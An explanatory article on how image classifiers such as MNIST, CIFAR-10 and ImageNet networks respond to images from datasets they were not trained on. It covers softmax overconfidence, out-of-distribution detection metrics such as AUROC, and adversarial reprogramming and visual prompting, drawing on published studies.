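# What image classifiers do with images from a dataset they were not trained on

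## What happens when a classifier is given an image from another dataset?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. A developer trains the network on many images that people have labelled, then checks its accuracy on other images from the same collection. This check relies on the assumption that the images the classifier is later used on will come from the same source as its training images, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption. Researchers call images from that source in-distribution and images from a different source out-of-distribution, or OOD.

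In practice, the assumption fails easily. Yang and colleagues give the example of users uploading selfies to a food classifier. To study such failures in a controlled way, researchers take a classifier trained on one public dataset and run it on images from another. For example, a network trained only on the ten digits labels a photograph of a frog as a digit, in some experiments with high confidence.

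### From pixels to a label

An image reaches the network as a list of numbers: one brightness value per pixel if the image is grey, three (red, green and blue) if it is in colour. The network's layers turn this list into one raw score for each class on its label list. The raw score is the logit, and a ten-class network produces ten of them. A last step, the softmax function, converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that for ten classes with logits z₁ to z₁₀ the output for class k is

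pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀)).

The class with the largest output becomes the label, and the size of that output is the confidence.

Suppose nine of the ten logits are 0 and the tenth is 5. Each of the nine contributes exp(0) = 1 to the total, and the tenth contributes exp(5), about 148.4. The confidence is 148.4 / 157.4, or about 94%. If the tenth logit is 8, it contributes about 2,981 and the confidence rises to 99.7%. If it is 2, the confidence is only 45%, and if it is 0, every class gets 10%. Modest differences between logits therefore produce large differences in confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) give the exponential's fast growth as a reason softmax so often produces high-confidence predictions.

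Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Nine logits of −20 and one of −15 give the top class the same 94% confidence as nine logits of 0 and one of 5. So an image that scores poorly for every class can get the same confidence as an image that scores well for one of them.

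The label list has no entry for "none of these", so the network computes no logit for that option and can't assign it any probability. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, point out that such a network always has a most likely class. In one of their examples, a network trained on everyday photographs labels a picture of rocks as a baseball. The closest a classifier can come to abstaining is to give all ten classes equal or almost equal outputs. Even then, ordinary software returns the class with the highest output, or the first in the list if there is a tie, so any uncertainty shows only in the confidence.

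Developers can add an "other" class for images that belong to none of a classifier's existing classes, but Bendale and Boult argue that they cannot supply training examples of everything the classifier might receive. In a small experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the "other" class. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the two classes the network had to recognise.

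### The datasets

Six datasets supply most of the experiments on this question.

| Dataset | What the images show | Size and colour | Classes | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 70,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothes, shoes and bags | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 70,000 |
| EMNIST (Letters) | Handwritten letters | 28 × 28, grey | 26 | 145,600 |
| SVHN | Digits from house numbers | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | Over 600,000 |
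| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 60,000 |
| ImageNet (challenge version) | Photographs of objects | Colour, often scaled to 256 × 256 | 1,000 | About 1.4 million |

MNIST, from 1998, is the oldest of the six. Its digits come from handwriting that the US standards institute NIST collected from census employees and high-school students. For *EMNIST*, Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017) converted both letters and digits from the same archive. Some versions of EMNIST mix the two. The Letters version merges upper and lower case and has 26 classes, according to NIST. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) made *Fashion-MNIST* from product photographs from the online shop Zalando. They gave it the same image size, file format, and training and test split as MNIST so that researchers can switch datasets by changing a download address.

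The colour datasets are more varied. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of digits cut out of Google Street View pictures. Its description on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, calls it similar in flavour to MNIST but significantly harder. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes ImageNet's images as photographs from Flickr and search engines, each with exactly one correct label out of 1,000; 1,281,167 of them are for training. The originals vary in size but are commonly scaled to 256 by 256 pixels, the size that *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) lists.

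### Fitting a digit into a photograph network

A network trained on MNIST can take Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST images unchanged. An MNIST digit must be converted before it can be given to a network trained on colour photographs such as those in CIFAR-10, because the digit has 28 × 28 = 784 values and a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. The usual method is to enlarge the digit to 32 × 32, either by adding a two-pixel border on every side or by stretching it and interpolating the new pixels, and then copy its 1,024 grey values into each of the red, green and blue channels. The last step is to shift and scale the pixel values in the same way as the network's training images.

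An ImageNet network with 256 by 256 inputs requires stretching the image much further. The same 784 numbers have to fill 196,608 input values, and each original pixel spreads over a patch about nine pixels wide. The result is a large, blurred, colourless stroke on a flat background, which a person still reads as a 7.

The opposite conversion discards information. Hendrycks and Gimpel shrank CIFAR-10 photographs and removed their colour before feeding them to a digit network. They write that images "are resized when necessary", but don't specify how. Adding a border gives the network different pixels from stretching the image, so two experiments that both report "MNIST digits on a CIFAR-10 network" may not have used the same images.

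Conversion can make images from one dataset look much like those from another. To make Fashion-MNIST, Xiao and colleagues trimmed the margins of each product picture, shrank it by skipping rows and columns, sharpened it, centred it, inverted the brightness and removed the colour. The inversion turned a light background dark, as in MNIST. A digit network given one of these images is therefore given a fashion item in a visual style close to that of its training data.

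### Two ways an image can be unfamiliar

Images from another dataset can differ from the training images in appearance, in the classes they show, or in both. Researchers call a change in appearance covariate shift and a change to new classes semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, a 2024 analysis of the field's benchmarks, treats these as two independent axes. Its example of semantic shift is a vision system that is shown a bicycle, a category it was never trained on. Its example of covariate shift is a system that has to work at night, when the categories are familiar and only the lighting has changed.

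Let X be an image and Y its class. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of X while P(Y | X), the relation between image and class, stays the same. Yang and colleagues write semantic shift as a change in P(Y), the distribution of classes. But P(Y) also changes when the old classes only become more or less frequent, for instance when a batch of mail contains unusually many 7s. Semantic shift requires that some classes in the new data never occurred in training.

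An image from another dataset has a correct label only if it belongs to one of the classes the network was trained on. SVHN house numbers look quite different from MNIST digits, with colour, shadows and bits of neighbouring digits, but an MNIST network still has the right label for a 3, so accuracy measures how well it does. All ten of its labels are wrong for a sandal from Fashion-MNIST, and Li and colleagues write that the model "has no hope of reaching a correct label". "Misclassification" then means only that the network returned a label, which it does for every image, so the error rate is 100% by construction and doesn't measure the network's quality.

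Software can hide the mismatch between two datasets' classes. MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 all store their labels as the numbers 0 to 9, but 7 stands for a sneaker in Fashion-MNIST and a horse in CIFAR-10. A script that only compares numbers will score a digit network as correct when it labels a sneaker "7". Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have ten equally common classes, so even predictions unrelated to the images will get a meaningless "accuracy" of about 10%.

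Two datasets usually differ in both appearance and classes, as CIFAR-10 photographs and MNIST digits do. EMNIST letters look much more like MNIST digits, though Cohen and colleagues made each character fill slightly more of the frame. Some letters are also hard to tell apart from digits. A handwritten capital O may be indistinguishable from a zero, so a network that labels it "0" is wrong only because the dataset labels it as a letter. Photographs can be ambiguous too. Krizhevsky notes that neither the automobile nor the truck class of CIFAR-10 includes pickup trucks, but CIFAR-100 has a class for them, and it is debatable whether "truck" is a wrong label for a pickup. To avoid such disputes, Yang and colleagues advise using OOD test sets that share no labels with the training data, and Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far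 away from the training data*, removed the ImageNet classes that resemble CIFAR-10's before using the rest as unfamiliar images.

### Measuring confidence and separation

Since accuracy is not informative here, researchers look at the classifier's confidence. On familiar images, they can check whether nine in ten of the images given 90% confidence are labelled correctly. But when an image comes from a class the network never learned, the label cannot be correct, whatever the softmax output. Researchers therefore measure how high the confidence is and whether it is lower than on familiar images.

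Mean maximum confidence measures how confident a classifier is on a set of images. It is the average of the largest softmax output for each image. The standard measure of how well these scores separate familiar images from out-of-distribution (OOD) images is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret it as the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image. An AUROC of 50% is chance, and 100% means that every familiar image scores higher than every OOD image.

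A user who wants to reject unfamiliar images must also pick a cut-off. The false-positive rate at 95% true positives assumes a particular one. It sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then reports the share of OOD images that pass as well. ("Positive" means familiar in this usage, and lower is better.)

In an invented example, a digit classifier is given twenty test digits and ten photographs. It labels nineteen of the digits with 99% confidence and the other with 95%. It labels nine of the photographs with 90% confidence and the other with 99.5%.

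- The mean maximum confidence on the photographs is 91%, which is alarming for images that contain no digit.
- Of the 200 possible pairs of a digit and a photograph, the digit has the higher confidence in 180, so the AUROC is 90%.
- A threshold of 99% passes nineteen of the twenty digits and one of the ten photographs, so the false-positive rate is 10%.

The classifier is confident about nearly everything, but its confidence still separates the two groups well because it is even higher on digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel report a real digit network that behaved this way, with a mean confidence of 87% on grey CIFAR-10 photographs and an AUROC of 95%. A network can also have low confidence on unfamiliar images and still separate them poorly. When Hein and colleagues ran a CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10 images, its mean confidence was only 56%, but the AUROC was 72% and the false-positive rate was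 86%. Its mean confidence on its own test images was only 75%, so the two groups overlapped heavily. Mean confidence and AUROC therefore can't be inferred from each other, and a paper that reports only mean confidence doesn't show whether a threshold would have caught the unfamiliar images.

Neither the AUROC nor the false-positive rate depends on how common OOD images are. Suppose the invented classifier processes 10,000 images, of which 9,900 are digits and 100 are photographs. Its 99% threshold rejects 90 of the photographs and 495 (5%) of the digits. Only about 15% of the rejected images are then photographs, although the AUROC is still 90%.

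## What does a digit classifier say about photographs and clothes?

Between 2016 and 2018, several researchers tested small MNIST-trained networks on pictures without digits. The networks all classified digits well, but their confidence on the other pictures varied widely between experiments.

### A chicken, clothes and printed letters

In *Passing a Chicken through an MNIST Model*, Dupont (2018) trained a simple convolutional network on MNIST digits enlarged from 28 × 28 to 32 × 32 pixels. The network reached about 98% accuracy on test digits. Dupont then gave it a picture of a chicken, converted to a grey image of the same size. The network labelled the chicken a 5 with 99.9% confidence, which was higher than its confidence for many of the real 5s. The idea for the test came from a question at a panel discussion at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference.

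The chicken result could have been a fluke, so Dupont also ran the network on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images. Its confidence was above 99% on 63.4% of them, above 95% on 74.3% and above 75% on 88.9%. Dupont doesn't give the mean, but these shares imply that it is between 85% and 96%. I calculated this range by giving every image the lowest or highest possible confidence in its band, with 10% as the minimum for images at or below 75%.

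Hendrycks and Gimpel had already found high confidence in 2016 with a different kind of network. Their network had three fully connected layers of 256 units, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the layer before, and it misclassified 1.69% of test digits. They gave it grey CIFAR-10 photographs, handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, characters in printed typefaces from the notMNIST dataset, and two kinds of random noise. Gaussian noise draws each pixel value from a bell curve, and uniform noise makes every value in a range equally likely.

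| Images given to the digit network | Mean maximum confidence | AUROC against test digits |
|---|---|---|
| notMNIST (printed characters) | 92% | 85% |
| Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| Grey CIFAR-10 photographs | 87% | 95% |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 86% | 96% |
| Uniform noise | 83% | 99% |

The network's mean confidence on the test digits it misread was 86%, about the same as its mean confidence on photographs of objects such as frogs and trucks.

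### How confidence can be high and still separate the images

As in the invented example of twenty digits and ten photographs, the mean confidence on photographs and the AUROC can both be high because the network is even more confident about digits. The softmax formula shows why that extra confidence can look small. Suppose the network gives an image nine equal logits and one higher logit. A lead of 4.1 gives a confidence of 87%, and a lead of 9.1 gives 99.9%. The lead more than doubles, but the confidence rises by only 13 points because it cannot go above 100%. If photographs typically have leads of about 4 and digits about 9, the network is highly confident about both, yet nearly every digit ranks above nearly every photograph.

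For this one network, the higher the mean confidence on a set of images, the lower the AUROC. This makes sense because each set is compared with the same test digits.

Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that softmax confidence is a poor estimate of the chance of being right but a surprisingly good detector of unfamiliar images. Dupont was more pessimistic after sorting MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images by confidence and drawing each as a line coloured by dataset. If the digits had all scored higher, the plot would have shown two solid blocks, but the colours were mixed. Dupont gives no AUROC, and it could be fairly high even with some mixing, so it is hard to tell how much the two results disagree.

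We also can't tell from an AUROC of 95% whether a strict enough threshold would remove all the unfamiliar images. In *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017) tested this with a standard convolutional network trained on MNIST. They first removed Omniglot characters that even a person would read as digits. They then resized 31,460 Omniglot characters to 28 × 28 pixels and mixed them with MNIST digits, which made up 24% of the total.

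For each threshold, they measured the error rate among the images that passed, counting every label on an Omniglot character as an error. On MNIST alone, they could choose a threshold that kept around 90% of the digits and let no errors through. On the mixture, the error rate never went below 6.1%, though they had expected it to fall towards zero as they raised the threshold. Even at the highest possible threshold, a confidence of 1, 5,644 images passed, including 343 Omniglot characters, so no threshold could reject those characters without also rejecting every digit.

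Part of this is due to rounding. In exact arithmetic, a softmax output is always below 1 because the other classes add something to the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, it rounds to 1 once the top logit leads nine equal ones by about 19. Images with leads of 20 and 40 therefore get the same confidence, though a threshold on the logits might still separate them.

The 6.1% also depends on the mixture, which had about three characters for every digit. Only 1.1% of the Omniglot images (343 characters) reached the maximum, compared with more than half of the digits. With equal numbers of digits and characters, the error rate at that threshold would have been about 2%. This is consistent with the AUROC of 96% that Hendrycks and Gimpel found on Omniglot. Most characters score lower than most digits, and the small group that scores as high as any digit barely affects the AUROC. That group matters more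 than average performance to anyone who needs to exclude nearly all unfamiliar images.

A more recent experiment separated digits from other images more cleanly, but it used a different kind of training. *Network Inversion for Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes an MNIST network with an extra "garbage" class for images that are not digits. The network put 89.5% of Fashion-MNIST images and 80.4% of CIFAR-10 images in that class and classified the rest as digits. According to the paper, the unfamiliar images that the network classified as digits all had lower confidence than any familiar image. The extra class changes what the network learns, so these results don't replicate the earlier tests of ordinary digit networks.

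### Similar accuracy, very different confidence

Hein and colleagues found much lower confidence in 2018. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST in the usual way, and it misread only 0.51% of test digits. Its mean confidence was 99.1% on the test digits, 82.1% on EMNIST letters, 65.4% on Fashion-MNIST and 49.2% on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs.

Separation from the digits followed the same order, with an AUROC of 99.6% for the photographs, 97.2% for the clothes and 88.3% for the letters. A threshold that accepted 95% of the digits also accepted 0.3% of the photographs, 12.1% of the clothes and 37.4% of the letters.

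The figure for letters is less alarming than it looks because some handwritten letters are hard to tell from digits. Even among the letters a to d, which don't usually look like digits, Hein and colleagues found that the network gave the highest confidence to those written like a digit. It labelled them 0 or 6 with 100.0% confidence.

The digit classifier's confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs averages only 49%, but it labels some of them very confidently. *Supplement to “Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions”* (2019) lists one photograph that the network labelled a 2 with 99.60% confidence, followed by six that all scored above 98%. The network's confidence on one real digit, by contrast, was only 37.58%. Such extreme cases must be rare for the AUROC to reach 99.6%.

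Resemblance to digits doesn't seem to fully explain the order of the averages, with letters at the top and photographs at the bottom. Printed characters also come first in Hendrycks and Gimpel's results, but Gaussian noise, which looks nothing like a digit, comes a close second at 91%. Hein and colleagues' network had a mean confidence of only 46.3% on noise, but the two figures don't measure the same thing because the noise was made differently. Hein and colleagues scrambled the pixels of training images or drew random values, then blurred the result and stretched its contrast.

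The clothes and the grey photographs allow a closer comparison, because two networks were given images from the same dataset in each case.

| | Dupont | Hendrycks and Gimpel | Hein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Convolutional | Fully connected | Convolutional (LeNet) |
| Error on test digits | About 2% | 1.69% | 0.51% |
| Passes through the training data | Not stated | 30 | 100 |
| Weight decay | Not stated | Not stated | 0.0005 |
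| Treatment of training digits | Enlarged to 32 × 32 | None stated | Random crops |
| Mean confidence on Fashion-MNIST | 85–96% | Not tested | 65% |
| Mean confidence on grey CIFAR-10 | Not tested | 87% | 49% |

The networks' accuracies on digits differ by no more than about 1.5 percentage points, but their mean confidence differs by at least 20 points on the clothes and by 38 points on the photographs. Someone who knew only that a digit classifier was 98% or 99% accurate could not predict its confidence on a picture of a shirt.

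Weight decay is an obvious possible cause of the low confidence. This penalty on large weights pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training. Smaller weights tend to produce smaller logits with smaller gaps between them, and therefore lower confidence. Hein and colleagues say it is well known that weight decay alone reduces overconfidence, and they used it in all their networks to make ordinary training a stronger baseline for their own methods. They don't report an MNIST network without it, so their results can't show how much of the low confidence it explains.

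A rough calculation shows that a general shrinking of the logits could remove most of the confidence on photographs and leave the confidence on digits almost unchanged. In the earlier example of an image with nine equal logits and one that leads by 4.1, halving all ten lowers the confidence from 87% to 46%, a drop close to the difference between the two networks on grey photographs. For a digit with a lead of 14, halving the logits lowers the confidence only from over 99.99% to 99.2%.

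The size of the logits is probably not the whole explanation. In this simplified case, halving the logits leaves the images in the same order, so the AUROC would not change. But the AUROC on grey photographs was 95% for Hendrycks and Gimpel's network and 99.6% for Hein and colleagues'.

Chance may account for part of that gap. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a second MNIST classifier, also with three layers of width 256 but with an added component that learned to reconstruct the input. Using softmax confidence alone, it had an AUROC of 98% on grey photographs (95% for the first classifier), 87% on notMNIST (85%) and 88% on Gaussian noise (90%). Differences of two or three points between studies may therefore mean little. Hendrycks and Gimpel don't report the second classifier's mean confidence, so it is unclear how much mean confidence varies between similar networks.

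The effects of the other differences in the table are just as hard to judge. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, while a fully connected one learns a separate weight for each pixel, so the two may well respond differently to a photograph that fills the whole frame. Random crops shift the digits during training, which makes their exact position a less useful clue. Dupont's enlargement changed the pixels of both the digits and the clothes. Hein and colleagues compared training methods, including two meant to reduce overconfidence, but kept the architecture, weight decay and cropping the same. Hendrycks and Gimpel did not vary these three one at a time on MNIST either.

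*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) isolates one possible cause in a controlled experiment. It examines the last layer of a LeNet, which holds a list of weights for each class. The layer computes a class's logit by multiplying each weight by the matching output of the previous layer and adding up the products. Each list can be pictured as an arrow. In theory, the favoured arrangement for three classes is arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart.

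Pearce and colleagues fixed the arrows in several arrangements, good and bad, and trained the rest of the network on three of the ten MNIST digits. They also trained a version that learned its own arrows. Averaged over three training runs, every version was about 99.5% accurate, but the AUROC on Fashion-MNIST was high only for the evenly spaced arrows and the learned ones. Since the architecture, digits and clothes were the same throughout, the experiment shows that equally accurate networks can differ greatly in how well their confidence separates clothes from digits.

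The spacing of the arrows probably doesn't explain why the earlier studies disagree. Pearce and colleagues inspected networks with a normally trained last layer and found arrows of similar length and roughly even spacing across several architectures and datasets. The badly spaced versions were artificial, and nothing suggests that Dupont or Hendrycks and Gimpel used anything like them. A more direct test would be to retrain Hendrycks and Gimpel's network with and without weight decay, then with and without random crops, and compare its confidence on the same grey photographs.

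## What does a photograph classifier say about digits?

Researchers have also run the test in reverse, giving digits to networks trained on photographs. A CIFAR-10 network can only assign one of ten animal and vehicle labels, so it might label a handwritten 7 a truck. Besides how confident the network is, it matters whether its labels are arbitrary or depend on what the digit looks like. If they depend on the digit's appearance, someone who saw only the network's outputs could work out something about the digits.

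### Digits compared with unfamiliar photographs

Hein and colleagues trained one residual network (a deep convolutional network with shortcuts that skip over layers) on CIFAR-10 photographs and another on SVHN house numbers, then tested each on both datasets. Both datasets contain colour images of the same size, so they did not have to enlarge or recolour anything. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence was 80.0% on house numbers and 94.9% on its own test photographs. The SVHN network's mean confidence was 73.2% on CIFAR-10 photographs and 98.0% on its own house numbers.

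The photograph network separated familiar from unfamiliar images less well than the house-number network, with an AUROC of 85.0% against 93.8%. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the photograph network also accepted 78.3% of the house numbers, while the house-number network accepted only 34.8% of the photographs. This may be partly because CIFAR-10 is the harder dataset. The photograph network misclassified 8.87% of its own test images, compared with 3.53% for the house-number network, and a network with lower confidence on familiar images has a smaller gap between its scores for those and for unfamiliar ones.

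In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) studied attacks that start from unfamiliar images, and also recorded confidence on those images before altering them. Several of their networks had gone through adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images to make a network harder to fool. The table compares the mean confidence of two of these networks with that of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

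| Network | Familiar test images | Digits | Unfamiliar photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training (Hein and colleagues) | 95% | 80% (SVHN) | 74–76% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (Sehwag and colleagues) | 93% | 81% (MNIST) | 74–75% | 52% |
| ImageNet, a variant of adversarial training (Sehwag and colleagues) | 30% | 27% (MNIST) | 14–19% | 41% |

In all three rows, the photograph classifier is more confident about digits than about photographs of things it has never learned. The CIFAR-100 network that Hein and colleagues trained does not fit this pattern. Its mean confidence was 57% on house numbers, compared with 53% and 59% on two sets of unfamiliar photographs.

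The noise column is harder to compare because the two studies made their noise differently.

The low figure of 27% in the ImageNet row can't be generalized to other ImageNet networks, because the network behind it is unusual. It took small images of 64 × 64 pixels, labelled only 60.5% of its test images correctly and was hardly more confident about them than about digits. An ordinary ImageNet network in the same study, MobileNet, had a mean confidence of 71% on its own test images, but Sehwag and colleagues don't report its confidence on unmodified digits.

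A confidence of 27% also requires a larger logit lead with 1,000 classes than with ten. If the other 999 logits are equal, the top one must exceed them by about 5.9. In a ten-class network, the same lead gives a confidence of about 98%. The ImageNet network's low confidence is therefore compatible with a top logit well above the rest.

### One class takes most of the digits

Mean confidence doesn't show which labels the digits receive. Sehwag and colleagues looked at this with a CIFAR-10 network that had ordinary training and 95.1% accuracy. For each of its ten classes, they averaged the network's softmax output over 1,000 unfamiliar images. They report only the lowest and highest of the ten averages, which were 0.00 and 0.62 for MNIST digits.

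The paper's formula for the 0.62 averages over all 1,000 digits, whatever their label. The paper describes the figure as the average confidence with which the network predicts one of its classes, which reads like an average over only the digits that received that label. The 0.00 supports the first reading. The highest of ten outputs is always at least 0.10, so an average of only the highest outputs could not be near zero.

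An image's maximum confidence is at least as large as its output for any particular class, so the mean output of 0.62 for this class implies that the network's mean maximum confidence on digits was at least 62%. The network must also have predicted this class for at least 24% of the digits. A class that is not predicted has an output of at most 50%, so even if the output were 100% whenever the class was predicted and 50% whenever it was not, the network would have to predict it 24% of the time for the mean to reach 62%. The true share is probably much higher, and would be 62% if the network were fully confident about every digit.

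The same calculation on other images gives very different results.

| Images given to the CIFAR-10 network | Highest average output for any one class |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.97 |
| MNIST digits | 0.62 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.29 |
| Photographs from the internet | 0.20 |
| VOC12 photographs | 0.17 |

If the network spread its probability evenly over the ten classes, every average probability would be 0.10. The averages for photographs are fairly close to that, while the network gives noise images almost the same answer every time. This fits how varied the images are. Photographs differ in colour, background and subject, but MNIST digits are all pale strokes on black, and images of Gaussian noise look much alike. The network may be responding mainly to what all the digits have in common.

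The wrong labels are therefore not random, since random labels would be spread evenly. But you can tell little about which digit an image shows from a label that most digit images share. Sehwag and colleagues don't name the most common label or break the results down by digit, so the network could give nearly all 1s one label and nearly all 0s another.

### Labels that follow visible features

There doesn't seem to be a published tally of the ImageNet classes that plain MNIST digits receive. The closest evidence is from *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020), which compares people with ImageNet networks on distorted pictures of monkeys, apes and lemurs. The networks often labelled warped pictures "snail" or "coil", and green-tinted ones "cucumber". These labels are wrong, but each is clearly related to the shapes or colour in the picture.

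Digits could work the same way. ImageNet has classes for hooks, nails and matchsticks, and a 1 looks more like a nail than an 8 does. This is a guess, but researchers can test it by checking whether a photograph network's outputs can be translated back into digits. Most of the work on this aims instead to make a trained network do a new job without retraining it.

### Reprogramming a photograph network

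Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, made ImageNet networks classify MNIST digits without changing the networks' weights. They placed each 28 × 28 digit in the centre of a larger image and filled the rest with a coloured pattern. In a 299 × 299 image, the digit covers less than 1% of the area. They assigned the first ten ImageNet labels to the ten digits, then adjusted the pattern to make the network return the assigned label as often as possible. Every digit got the same pattern, so the pattern alone could not indicate which digit was shown.

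Six networks classified test digits with 95.0% to 97.5% accuracy. The assigned labels had nothing to do with the task. In a similar experiment on counting squares, "white shark" stood for three squares and "ostrich" for ten.

It may seem odd that a fixed frame can do this. In a purely linear network it couldn't. Let x be the digit's pixels, θ the frame's pixels, and v and w the weights that a linear network applies to each. The logit for a class would then be

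v · x + w · θ.

The second term is the same for every digit. A different frame could make "ostrich" more likely for all images but would not change how the network distinguishes a 3 from a 7. Elsayed and colleagues point out that reprogramming works only because real networks are nonlinear, so the frame can change how later layers respond to the digit.

To test whether the frame worked by using what the networks had learned about strokes and curves from photographs, Elsayed and colleagues shuffled the digits' pixels, which removed any resemblance to a photograph. Accuracy stayed at about 97%. They also tried untrained networks of the same six designs, with random weights. One reached 93.3%, but the others reached only 10% to 45%. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the original training matters, though they added that untrained networks might fail for a simple reason such as badly scaled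 weights.

Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, found evidence for that simpler reason. All the networks they tested contain batch normalisation layers, which use averages recorded during training to keep signals in a standard range. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so by default these layers do nothing. Englert and Lazić ran 50 images of random noise through each untrained network to fill in the averages, without changing the random weights.

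They also changed how they combined the digit and the pattern. In one successful version, they enlarged the digit to full size and blended it with the pattern, so that the digit made up about 4.6% of the mixture and was faintly visible. Test accuracy was between 88.8% and 91.8% for five of the six untrained networks and 72.0% for the sixth.

These networks had not been trained at all. Trained networks did somewhat better in the earlier experiments, though the two studies combined the images differently and can't be compared exactly. Success at reprogramming is weak evidence that a photograph network's ordinary labels for digits mean anything, because the pattern can create most of the connection between label and digit by itself.

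### Choosing the labels by looking at the network's answers

Elsayed and colleagues picked their ten labels without checking which labels the network tends to give to digits. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting*, compare this approach, known as random label mapping, with an alternative that uses the network's existing answers. (Visual prompting is another name for adding a trained pattern to every image.) In frequency-based label mapping, researchers first run the new images through the network without a trained pattern. They then assign to each new class the ImageNet label that its images receive most often:

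label for digit d = the ImageNet class s that maximises P(network's label is s | image shows d).

In an invented example, a network labels 60% of 1s and 30% of 7s "nail", and another 25% of 7s "hook". Each ImageNet label can stand for only one digit, so "nail" is assigned to 1 and "hook" to 7. Without any pattern, this translation would be right for 60% of 1s and 25% of 7s. If the network labelled every digit "nail", the translation would be right for only one of the ten digits. The concentration that Sehwag and colleagues found in a CIFAR-10 network is therefore an obstacle to this method. *AutoVP* (2023) describes a version that assigns several ImageNet classes to each new class, which helps if the network's answers for one digit are scattered over many labels.

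After choosing the labels, researchers usually train a pattern, which changes the classifier's predictions. Chen and colleagues trained a pattern and then repeated the frequency count on a dataset of flower photographs. The most common labels for some flowers had changed, and the new ones included "daisy", "egret" and "paper towel". Accuracy after training reflects both how well the labels distinguished the classes beforehand and what the pattern added.

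Results for house numbers suggest that the labels revealed little of use. *You Only Reprogram Once* (Li, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) reproduces figures from an earlier study in which researchers trained a pattern for ResNet-18, a fairly small ImageNet network, under each mapping. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, accuracy was 73.5% with random mapping and 73.1% with frequency-based mapping, so the choice of labels made almost no difference once a pattern had been trained. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, accuracy was 9.3% with random mapping and 62.9% with frequency-based mapping. ImageNet has many classes for dog breeds, so it matters a great deal which label stands for which breed.

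### What the network's outputs contain without a trained pattern

A network's label is only the top entry in a list of 1,000 logits, and the rest of the list may contain information that the label does not. "Truck" might be the highest score for both a 3 and a 7, while the scores for "hook" differ. Li, Ansari and colleagues used the whole list. They ran labelled training images through ResNet-18 once, without training a pattern, and calculated the average list of logits for each new class. To classify a new image with logits z, they gave each class c the score

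zᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c

and chose the class with the highest score. Here μ_c is the average list for class c, π_c is the share of training images in that class, and Σ records how the logits vary among images of the same class. Dividing by this variation (the Σ⁻¹ in the formula) gives more weight to logits that differ between classes and stay steady within them. The result is just a weighted sum of the 1,000 logits plus a constant. In practice, they also adjusted Σ to make it less sensitive to noise in the data.

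They then trained a pattern for up to 20 passes through the data, keeping it only if it improved accuracy on held-out images. The difference between the two results shows how much the pattern added. They tried three ways of presenting the images.

| Presentation to ResNet-18 | House numbers, no trained pattern | House numbers, trained pattern | CIFAR-10, no trained pattern | CIFAR-10, trained pattern |
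|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged to fill the input, pattern laid over the image | 60.6% | 84.7% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Enlarged to 192 × 192, pattern in a narrow border | 72.3% | 77.0% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| Original size in the centre, pattern around it | 50.8% | 72.9% | 60.7% | 66.9% |

With no trained pattern, the photograph network's scores for 1,000 kinds of animals and objects were enough to identify the digit in 51% to 72% of cases, compared with about 10% for random guessing. The scores therefore contain information about the digit, even though all the network's labels are wrong.

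When the images were enlarged, a trained pattern added nothing for CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, because the network's outputs already contained the information the pattern could have brought out, but it added between 5 and 24 points for house numbers. Li, Ansari and colleagues suggest this is because house numbers are too different from the categories the network learned.

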